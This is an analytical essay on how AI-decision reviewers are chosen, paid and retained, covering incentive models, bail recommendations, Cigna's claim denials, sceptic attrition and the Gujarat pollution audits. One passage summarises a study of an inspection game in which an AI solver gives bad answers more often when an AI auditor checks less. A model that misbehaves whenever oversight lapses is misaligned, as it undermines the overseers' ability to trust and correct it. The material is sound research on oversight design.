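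Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent their professions, but if their attitude is common, choosing reviewers for their values will achieve less inside a company than in an online experiment, where no employer sets guidelines.

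### Three qualifications that are easy to confuse

A selector who asks only for a qualified doctor or recruiter is screening for domain knowledge, the ability to judge the case itself. Domain knowledge is the easiest qualification to test directly. The selector can give candidates old cases without any AI proposal and compare their decisions with the known answers.

Knowing how the system fails is different from knowing the subject. It includes knowing which mistakes the system tends to make, how often it makes them, and when they have become more frequent. A physician can recognise a heart murmur and not realise that the classifier has stopped working. Telling reviewers the error rates may not be enough, since the Danish physicians had the figures and still misread the AI's negative results. An institution could test this knowledge by giving candidates cases seeded with the kinds of errors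 its own system makes, adding more errors partway through, and asking whether anything has changed. Reviewers can probably learn much of this on the job, provided that somebody tells them which of their decisions were wrong.

The third qualification is willingness to act on a doubt. The Greek teachers who marked exercises for Goulas and colleagues could count the correct answers on a checklist, yet many left the grade too close to the one they were shown. More training in the subject would hardly have helped them. An institution could detect this problem by asking reviewers to record privately how likely they think each proposal is to be wrong. A reviewer who often records a high probability and then approves the proposal has doubts but is not acting on them.

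Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Neither these conditions nor the AI Act's requirements for overseers cover reviewers' values. Even if they had met all four conditions, the recruiters and bankers who put their company first might have seen no reason to object to a recommendation they thought unfair.

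## What reviewers gain or lose by objecting

The recruiters and bankers who put their company's interests first had little to gain personally from objecting to an unfair recommendation. Many reviewers are in a similar position, because checking takes effort, an objection may annoy a manager, and the person who benefits from a correction is usually a stranger.

### When checking is worth the effort

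A simple model shows how these pressures combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer cares only about their own gains and losses. They will examine a proposal if

p × d × (B − r) > c

where:

- p = the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the proposal is wrong
- d = the chance that examining a wrong proposal reveals the error
- B = what the reviewer personally gains by catching an error, such as praise, a bonus or an escape from blame
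- r = what objecting costs the reviewer personally, such as extra paperwork or a manager's irritation
- c = the cost of the effort, in money.

The left-hand side is the most that checking can be worth to the reviewer. In the table, d is 0.7 and B is £20 throughout. The last column assumes that the reviewer values their time at 35p a minute.

| Situation | p | r | Checking is worth up to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
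| Starting point | 5% | £0 | 70p | 2 minutes |
| Objecting has a cost | 5% | £8 | 42p | 72 seconds |
| More accurate AI system | 1% | £0 | 14p | 24 seconds |
| Both changes | 1% | £8 | 8p | 14 seconds |

A better AI system and a penalty for objecting both reduce scrutiny. If the penalty reaches £20, the reviewer has no reason to check, however easy it is. Above £20, a reviewer who noticed an error by accident would keep quiet about it. Some of the Polish employment advisers whose managers prohibited overrides may have been in this position.

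In the model, a reviewer's attitude towards AI affects p, which is the error rate they believe the system has, not its real one. With the same job and pay, a sceptic who thinks one proposal in ten is wrong would find checking worth £1.40, while an enthusiast who thinks one in a hundred is wrong would find it worth £0.14. Expertise raises d and may lower c. But the employer largely controls B and r, and if reviewers lose as much as they gain by objecting, hiring sceptics or experts will not help.

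The model leaves out duty. Many people check because they think they should, or because they care what happens to the pupil or patient. One could count a clear conscience as part of B, but then the model could explain almost any behaviour.

It also leaves out needless overrides. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the correct proposals they examine, and each mistake costs them £5 in embarrassment. When 5% of proposals are wrong, the expected embarrassment is 47.5p, which must be subtracted from the 70p expected gain from checking. When only 1% are wrong, the expected embarrassment is about 50p and the expected gain is 14p, so a selfish reviewer would do better not to check, even if checking took no effort.

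### Less effort on confident predictions

People seem to work less hard when an AI system's prediction is confident. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant judged 30 statements and saw how likely GPT-4o thought each one was to be true. The researchers had adjusted these predictions so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a prediction of 70% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning another $20.

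Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 100% than when it was 50%. This fits the effort model, since a confident prediction is less likely to be wrong. Yet participants gave the predictions too little weight. When a prediction was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it.

These findings are compatible because deciding how much to check is separate from deciding what to conclude. People can rely on the AI enough to check less and still not follow its predictions. For example, someone who sees a prediction that a statement is 90% likely to be true might only glance at a search page, get the impression that the statement is false, and trust that impression over the prediction.

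Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that this overconfidence was the main problem. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. For radiologists in an earlier study by two of the same researchers, the main problem was neglecting the AI. The three researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves.

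Participants put in slightly less effort when they saw the AI's predictions, but this had little effect on accuracy. In a second round of the experiment, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement with the predictions and 48 without them. The researchers estimate that the lower effort made participants' own information point to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often. The loss was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements the AI rated as probably false. It could also be larger in other jobs. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people did better overall with a less precise AI.

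The fact-checking experiment provides little evidence about B or r, because the researchers did not vary the pay and no participant had a manager to displease. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, which few reviewers do at work. Beck and colleagues did vary the reward in their experiment with emissions tables, but the small bonus made no meaningful difference.

### A recommendation that shares the blame

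Judges in Kentucky decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. In early 2011, court officers described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the defendant's risk level, which was based on a checklist that gave points for things such as missed court dates. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

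In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The risk levels were already available before the law, so for most judges the recommendation added no information about the defendant. Using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants covered by the recommendation and for those who were not. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40%.

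The law also required officers to mention the risk level, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they heard it for the first time. The 30–40% estimate allows for this. As a further check, Albright looked at people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

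Albright suggests that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases a defendant who is then arrested again, the judge looks mistaken, but the legislature shares the blame if the law recommended release. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail is less likely to be blamed, because nobody can show what the defendant would have done if released.

In the effort model, a recommendation that reduces the reviewer's share of the blame lowers B, because the reviewer has less to fear from missing an error. It may also raise r, since the reviewer alone is blamed for a bad override. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

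The Kentucky results fit this explanation but do not prove it. They suggest that the recommendation did more than give judges information. But judges may also have followed it out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid giving a reason for an override, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In an abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more cautiously of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". The checklist was also much simpler than most AI systems.

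An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges followed the recommendations. It also found that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, who measured bail decisions. For instance, if judges stopped requiring money bail from people who would have paid it, their decisions would change but the number of people in jail would not.

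### Output targets at Cigna

An employer can also discourage scrutiny by rewarding speed. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, a large US health insurer. Software checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and flagged any mismatch. A company doctor then signed the denial. The software followed a fixed list and was not AI, but the doctor's role was much like that of someone reviewing an AI system's proposals.

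According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

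Almost every term in the effort model discouraged scrutiny here. Opening the files would have put a doctor behind on the scorecard, which raised c. For doctors who left the files closed, d was close to zero, since they had almost no chance of finding an error. B was probably small too, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and few wrong denials would have come back to the doctor who signed them.

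Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. ProPublica's figures do not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica's main example was a $350 vitamin D test, which an independent reviewer later found to be medically necessary. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticises the choice of this case, though it expresses little doubt that Cigna denies some claims it should pay.

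*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, April 2024) reported that Cigna had threatened to fire Debby Day, a medical director who said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Day alleged that Cigna used review speed to determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said the scores did not track individual doctors. If Day is right, doctors who spent longer on files could have earned less.

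### Blame without power

Kentucky's judges could share the blame for a mistake, but other reviewers take more blame than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

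One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident.

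Elish studies how people assign blame after an accident, not how fear of blame affects reviewers beforehand. In the effort model, this fear raises B, because catching an error spares the reviewer the consequences of missing it. This should increase scrutiny if the reviewer can find errors. But suppose B rises tenfold to £200, while d falls from 0.7 to 0.02 because the reviewer sees only a score and not the evidence behind it. If p is 5%, the value of checking falls from £0.70 to £0.20.

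A reviewer in this position who fears blame has better ways to avoid it than checking. They could reject every proposal that looks slightly doubtful, which would produce many needless overrides, or approve everything and keep a record that they followed the procedure. An institution that wants to hold its reviewers responsible should therefore first make sure they can see the evidence and change the result.

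### Inspectors who rarely find anything

In the effort model, a reviewer who thinks errors are rare has little reason to look for them. Inspection games extend this reasoning to cases where the party being inspected reacts. The inspector decides whether to check, and the other party decides whether to follow the rules.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game of this kind between two AI agents. A solver gives answers that may be good or bad, and an auditor decides whether to check them. The auditor gets a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for every check, and pays an extra cost for a false alarm when the answer turns out to be good. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of good answers is below

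(reward for a catch − cost of a check) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If a catch earns the auditor £20, a check costs 70p and false alarms are free, the auditor stops checking once fewer than 3.5% of answers are bad. If each false alarm costs £1, that cutoff rises to about 8%.

When the auditor stops checking, the solver has a reason to misbehave again, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the solver sometimes gives bad answers and the auditor sometimes checks. The share of bad answers depends on the auditor's incentives, while the rate of checking depends on the solver's. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment would halve the rate of checking and leave the share of bad answers unchanged. To reduce bad answers, whoever designs the rewards would have to make checking easier or reward the auditor more for catching them.

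Agarwal, Lin and colleagues tested their approach by training language models to write and check code, so their results do not show that human inspectors behave this way. Most of the systems that human reviewers check also do not react to the reviewers. An essay-scoring engine does not make more mistakes when human scorers stop checking it, although its supplier might spend less on quality if nobody complained.

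This could make the problem worse for human reviewers. In the game, the solver's misbehaviour eventually makes checking worthwhile again. If an engine's error rate stays low, scorers have no such reason to resume checking, and they may not notice if the engine later gets worse.

### Changing the incentives

Seeded errors can give reviewers a reason to keep looking. If 1% of an AI system's proposals are wrong and the institution adds two seeded errors to every 98 real proposals, about 3% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. If each catch earns the reviewer £20, checking a proposal is worth about 42p instead of 14p.

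The reward should also depend on how reviewers treat correct proposals, since otherwise they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. An institution could pay reviewers for each seeded error they catch and deduct money each time they reject an old case known to be correct. It should test whether the reward works before relying on it.

A reward that gets reviewers to catch seeded errors may not make them willing to object to real proposals. A manager who planted an error wants reviewers to find it, but may be less pleased when they block a real proposal that would save the company money. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PXDX list, it expected the extra denials to save about $2.4 million a year. Reviewers who catch seeded errors may still learn to let profitable errors pass, so the institution also has to remove any penalty for objecting.

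Reviewers lose less by checking carefully when they have protected time, which managers agree not to count against their output. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for officials to accept what an AI system produces. This is an opinion article, but Cigna's scorecards are consistent with its argument. Spatola also describes research in which people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors. If the same happens to reviewers, those who have worked at speed for a long time may need practice at finding errors as well as more time.

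Protected time is expensive. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours, equivalent to nearly 80 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

A cheaper option is to give reviewers only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate the effect of this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. People who saw its prediction for every statement would classify 83.0% correctly, compared with 86.4% if they accepted every prediction. If people judged only the 14% of statements where their help was most useful, accuracy would reach 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. Reviewers would not see the cases where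 the AI was confident but wrong, so an institution should still send them a random sample of the confident cases.

Many institutions ask for a reason only when a reviewer rejects a proposal, as Kentucky did when judges departed from the recommendation. This adds to the work of objecting. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, even having to type in the right value made people object less. Requiring a reason for acceptance too would remove this difference, and might also lead reviewers to notice problems as they looked for something to write.

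Under this remedy, giving reasons can become a formality. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation by saying "flight risk", and a reviewer could type "agree with score" a hundred times a day. The requirement would be harder to evade if reviewers had to name a fact from the file that did not appear in the proposal. A benefits officer, for instance, might cite a bank statement. Because this would take time even when the proposal was correct, an institution could ask for such reasons only in a random sample of cases, and tell reviewers which ones only after they had decided.

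## Who enters the reviewing role and who stays

Incentives affect who takes a reviewing job and who keeps it, as well as how carefully reviewers work. An oversight body can become more accepting of an AI system's proposals even if none of its members changes their mind, because sceptics may apply less often than people who like AI, do worse in interviews or resign sooner. Each of these would be a selection effect, which is a difference between the people who hold a role and the wider pool, caused by how people enter or leave the role.

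Some evidence suggests that people who like AI are more willing to apply for reviewing roles. The evidence that sceptics are more likely to leave is weaker and indirect, and the idea that employers prefer reviewers who tend to accept AI output is mostly conjecture.

### Who applies

*Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,201 crowdworkers living in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which AI models supply some of the answers. Members of such a panel might check answers that a model had given in their place, which resembles a reviewer's work. Of the respondents, 69% said they would probably join, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those who would probably join the AI panel had a more positive attitude towards AI than the rest (an average score of 3.63 against 3.13).

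Participants only said what they would do, and all of them already did paid tasks online. They were much more willing to join when the data were not sensitive, the AI had little autonomy and the pay was high than when all three were reversed. Better terms might therefore bring in some sceptics, but the researchers report this result for participants as a whole, and sceptics may have responded less to the terms.

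The nearest direct evidence on reviewers comes from the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which more than half of the crowdworkers had not taken the attitude survey. These workers missed errors about as often as the half of the surveyed workers who liked AI more. If their attitudes had been typical of the surveyed workers, one would expect their results to fall between those of the two halves. Beck and colleagues note that an employer who recruits without a survey, as is usual, would get people like these.

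Nobody measured the unsurveyed workers' attitudes to AI, so something other than attitudes may explain their results. Workers aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones, and the unsurveyed group may have been younger. The surveyed workers had also accepted two invitations a week apart, which may mean they were unusually reliable. If reliable people miss fewer errors whatever they think of AI, unsurveyed workers with average attitudes would miss about as many errors as the weaker half of the surveyed group. A liking for AI cannot have led the unsurveyed workers to take the job unless the advertisement mentioned AI.

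Beck and colleagues warn about AI researchers who evaluate AI systems. Self-selection is stronger among these researchers than among crowdworkers, because they have chosen a career in AI rather than accepted a short task. Few people who think AI is worthless would choose that career, so a company that draws evaluators from its own AI staff starts with a pool that already excludes most of them. But some people enter the field because AI worries them, and a team of such people could be more suspicious of AI than the public is.

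### Whom employers choose

An employer can unintentionally select reviewers who tend to accept the AI's output. For example, a manager who judges trial shifts by the number of cases completed will tend to reject applicants who read every file. In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. But after Beck and colleagues controlled for attitudes, demographic traits and the version of the task, slower workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they made more needless overrides. Ranking otherwise similar workers by speed would probably have favoured those who let errors through. Cigna rated the doctors it already employed partly by speed, but it is conjecture that employers choose new reviewers this way.

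If employers also ask for experience with AI agents, they may attract enthusiasts without getting better reviewers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people each worked with an AI agent on six programming tasks, two with a "silent" defect, two with a blatant one and two with none. People who considered themselves proficient in the programming language Python were more effective at oversight. Those who often delegated work to AI agents were no more thorough or effective than those who did so less often, though a study this small could miss a modest benefit.

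Interviews may also miss a person's willingness to intervene, which Gaube and colleagues list alongside authority and expertise. They link it to risk tolerance and a sense of responsibility. An applicant who politely disputes the interviewer's account of the system may have the willingness the job requires but lose the position to someone more agreeable. This is also conjecture, and a good interviewer might count the disagreement in the applicant's favor.

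### Who leaves

An institution could lose its sceptics if managers repeatedly overrule them. After a manager has overruled 20 of their objections, a benefits officer might find another job, while a colleague who accepts nearly every proposal avoids these conflicts and stays. The available evidence comes from questionnaires about health workers' feelings and plans, not from records of actual resignations.

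*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at Chinese hospitals. In groups weighted to be comparable, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI to interpret images had symptoms of burnout, against 38.6% of the others. The association was stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI and among those with heavy workloads. It was not statistically significant among those with high acceptance.

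*Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and the profession, cites a review that linked burnout in physicians to a more than threefold increase in intention to leave. Together, these findings suggest that using AI may lead radiologists who dislike it to leave. But Liu and colleagues' measure of acceptance combined attitudes with knowledge, confidence and willingness to learn, so "low acceptance" may partly mean that a radiologist had never learned to use the tool.

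The cause could also run the other way. *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey of trainees, reports that those with symptoms of burnout were less positive about AI's usefulness, but exhausted doctors may be less positive about any new tool. The same problem affects a survey cited in *Perspectives on AI-Driven Nursing Science Among Nursing Professionals from China*, in which nurses with a positive attitude towards AI were more likely to intend to stay in nursing. Contented nurses may be more positive about everything at work, including AI.

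Enthusiasts might leave sooner than sceptics. Someone who takes a reviewing job because they find AI exciting could find a queue of benefit claims disappointing, while a sceptic might stay because they feel a duty to.

### Dull work without visible results

Poor job quality can drive out both groups. In the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, some participants reported feeling useless, bored or tired after only 20 minutes of checking. How they felt depended partly on what they were looking for. One participant, who tried to stop students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

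In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 students. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week, alongside their usual teaching and marking. They had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but described the task as boring and "like a chore".

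The tutors' main complaint was that they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them influence the assistant, so the team used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week nine. The tutors also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One noticed that he or she had called something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another.

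One tutor found correcting the assistant's misbehaviour "empowering", and several expected the work to feel more worthwhile if they could see its effect. In questionnaires after the change to the assistant and several improvements to the interface, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery. But in the final workshop, the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered.

The study did not measure departures, and these tutors are unlikely to resemble full-time reviewers. But it suggests a reason why careful objectors might leave first. When the institution ignores comments, a reviewer who spends ten minutes explaining each objection has wasted that time, while one who approves nearly everything loses little. If so, an employer could keep more of its objectors by telling them what happened to each objection and, if a manager rejected it, why.

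### How small differences add up

A simple model shows how unequal departure rates would change a body that stays the same size and fills every vacancy. It divides members into sceptics and people favourable to AI, with:

- s = the share of sceptics in the body
- q = the share of sceptics among recruits
- a = the share of sceptics who leave each year
- b = the share of favourable members who leave each year.

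Each year, the sceptics who leave make up a × s of the body. Recruits replace everyone who left, so the sceptics who join make up q × [a × s + b × (1 − s)]. The share of sceptics stops changing when these two amounts are equal, which gives

s/(1 − s) = [q/(1 − q)] × (b/a)

In an invented example, half of recruits are sceptics and half are favourable, and 30% of sceptics and 10% of favourable members leave each year. The ratio of sceptics to favourable members then settles at 1 × (10% ÷ 30%), or one to three.

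The table starts with a body in which half the members are sceptical. In the last column, recruits have the same mix of attitudes as the current members, as might happen if members recommend their friends or choose people like themselves.

| Year | Sceptics, if half of recruits are sceptics | Sceptics, if recruits mirror members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 33% | 26% |
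| 10 | 28% | 11% |
| Long run | 25% | 0% |

If sceptics catch 70% of errors and favourable members catch 50%, and each case goes to one reviewer at random, the average detection rate falls from 60% towards 55% in the first scenario and towards 50% in the second. Even losing half of the body's sceptics lowers detection by only five percentage points. The drop would be larger if the gap between the two groups' detection rates were wider, but Beck and colleagues' results do not give a reliable figure for that gap.

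Small differences at each step of selection multiply. Suppose half of the people qualified for a job are sceptics, but they are 20% less likely than the others to apply, 20% less likely to get the job if they apply, and stay for 20% less time on average. The ratio of sceptics to other members is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so sceptics make up only 34% of the body. A manager looking at any one step might not notice a 20% difference.

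The model treats people's attitudes as fixed once they arrive. In the survey of radiology trainees, those who used AI at work were more likely to think it could improve diagnosis. Using it may have made them more favourable, or those who already favoured it may have used it more. If sceptics change their minds on the job, their share will fall further than the formula predicts, but if favourable members become sceptical after seeing enough mistakes, it will fall less or even rise.

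### Losing the ability to review

Reviewers who stay may become worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI erodes the abilities it requires. The paper builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation, that as a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that overseers may eventually lose the necessary skills and knowledge.

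In the programming study, knowing Python helped people oversee an agent, and programmers have traditionally learned by writing code themselves. If agents write most of the code, experienced programmers will get out of practice and beginners may never become good enough to check it. Mitchell and colleagues consider this problem especially serious for people learning a new task. It could reduce the supply of good reviewers for years, so an employer could recruit people with a perfect balance of attitudes and still have few who can recognise a mistake.

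Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Their position paper relies partly on preliminary evidence, including users' own reports of declining attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The paper does not measure how quickly reviewers lose the ability to catch errors.

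If the loss is real, keeping reviewers for as long as possible may be a mistake. A sceptic who catches 70% of errors on joining but loses two percentage points a year will do no better after ten years than a favourable newcomer who catches 50%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotating them between assisted and unassisted work. Essay scorers, for instance, could spend one day a week marking essays that the engine has not scored. This would use up some of the time the engine was supposed to save, but the scorers' unaided marks would also be useful for checking the engine.

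### Selecting on performance

An employer who wants reviewers to catch errors can test how well applicants do this instead of asking their opinions of AI. Each applicant would check old cases, some with seeded errors, and the employer would count missed errors and needless overrides. Applicants cannot pass by pretending to be sceptical, and an AI enthusiast who checks well gets the job. If scepticism does improve checking, the test will still favour sceptics.

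In the programming study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so such a test must give all applicants the same cases, and enough of them to cover different kinds of error. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. If practice explains some of this improvement, a test without a warm-up could reject people who would soon become good at the job.

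A hiring test cannot show how someone will behave after a year of quotas and overruled objections, so the employer should keep seeding errors after hiring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing seeded errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. An employer who wants honest results should therefore be slow to dismiss people for poor ones. Still, if contract renewals have to depend on a measure, the share of seeded errors caught is better than speed. In the invented example, reversing the departure rates so that 10% of sceptics and 30% of favourable members left each year would raise the sceptics' share to 75% and average detection to 65%.

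### Recruiting widely and asking why people leave

Recruiting from a wider pool can prevent the worst outcome in the model, in which recruits copy the current members and sceptics disappear. An institution could advertise outside its own AI staff and describe the job as finding mistakes rather than as working with advanced AI. This costs little and doesn't require asking anyone about their opinions, but nobody is likely to know how well it works until employers compare the applicants that different advertisements attract.

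Wider recruitment is a poor way to make up for sceptics leaving at a higher rate than other reviewers. At the departure rates in the example, three-quarters of recruits would have to be sceptics just to keep their share of the body at half. Persuading more sceptics to stay would probably be easier and would save on training.

Exit interviews can help explain why reviewers leave, but reviewers who need a reference from their manager may cite a long commute when the manager is the real reason. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should therefore conduct the interviews. That person should also ask the same questions of reviewers who stay, because otherwise the institution may attribute departures to a complaint that everyone shares.

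Records would often be more informative than interviews. An institution could compare members who left with those who stayed on how they performed on seeded errors, how often they objected and how often a manager overruled them. The comparison would need several years of data or a large pool of members. At the departure rates in the example, a pool of 15 sceptics and 15 favourable members would lose four or five sceptics and one or two favourable members in a typical year, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

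### Should institutions hire sceptics?

Sceptics also reject more correct proposals, as they did in the emissions experiment, which is an obvious objection to hiring them. Of the two invented reviewers with equal sensitivity but different thresholds, the sceptic made about seven more needless overrides than the other reviewer for each extra error caught when the AI system was right 90% of the time. If the system were right 98% of the time, the figure would be about 39.

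Needless overrides can harm the people a decision affects, for instance when a reviewer refuses an honest claimant whom the system had correctly approved. They can also weaken the sceptics' position, because a manager who receives many bad objections may start to dismiss good ones unread. The reviewers who made the good objections may then leave.

Preferring sceptics is easier to defend where a missed error could kill someone, or where an institution knows that its usual recruitment brings in mostly enthusiasts, since recruiting some sceptics would then only restore the balance of the wider pool. Elsewhere, hiring on test results is the better policy, because the institution can decide how many needless overrides it will tolerate for each error caught and choose applicants on that basis. It could still survey its reviewers' attitudes anonymously each year. If the share of sceptics kept falling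 while recruitment stayed the same, managers would have reason to examine how they had been handling objections.

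## Overseers chosen or paid by those they oversee

The organisation that uses an AI system often also appoints the people who check it. Whoever chooses, pays, reappoints or dismisses overseers can weaken their scrutiny without telling them to approve anything.

The simplest way for an organization to soften oversight of its decisions is to pick agreeable overseers. A hospital could fill the board that reviews its diagnostic software with five experts who have all praised such software in public. Each may be honest and well qualified, but the board will probably object less than one with a wider range of views. Reviewers also select themselves by applying or resigning, but here the hospital selects them and has an interest in the outcome of their review.

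Pay and renewal affect overseers already in the job because objecting can lose them money. If an overseer has a contract worth £30,000 a year, and each objection lowers the chance of renewal by one percentage point, each objection costs the overseer £300 on average, even if nobody mentions renewal.

The appointing party can also limit the body's mandate. A board that may consider only a benefits algorithm's accuracy cannot ask whether the city should be scoring applicants at all. Finally, the appointing party can dissolve the body. Even if it never does, members who want the body to survive may save their objections for the worst cases.

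The strongest evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from outside AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

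The old system's written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also withdraw certification for false reports. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

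For the plants in the treatment group, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
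- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

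Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat readings put 59% over the limit. 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. For particulates, however, 39% of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

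Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the improvement. An institution that finds its auditors too lenient might therefore get more honest reports by changing the terms they work under rather than replacing them.

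About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated reduction in average pollution also depends partly on a few untreated plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

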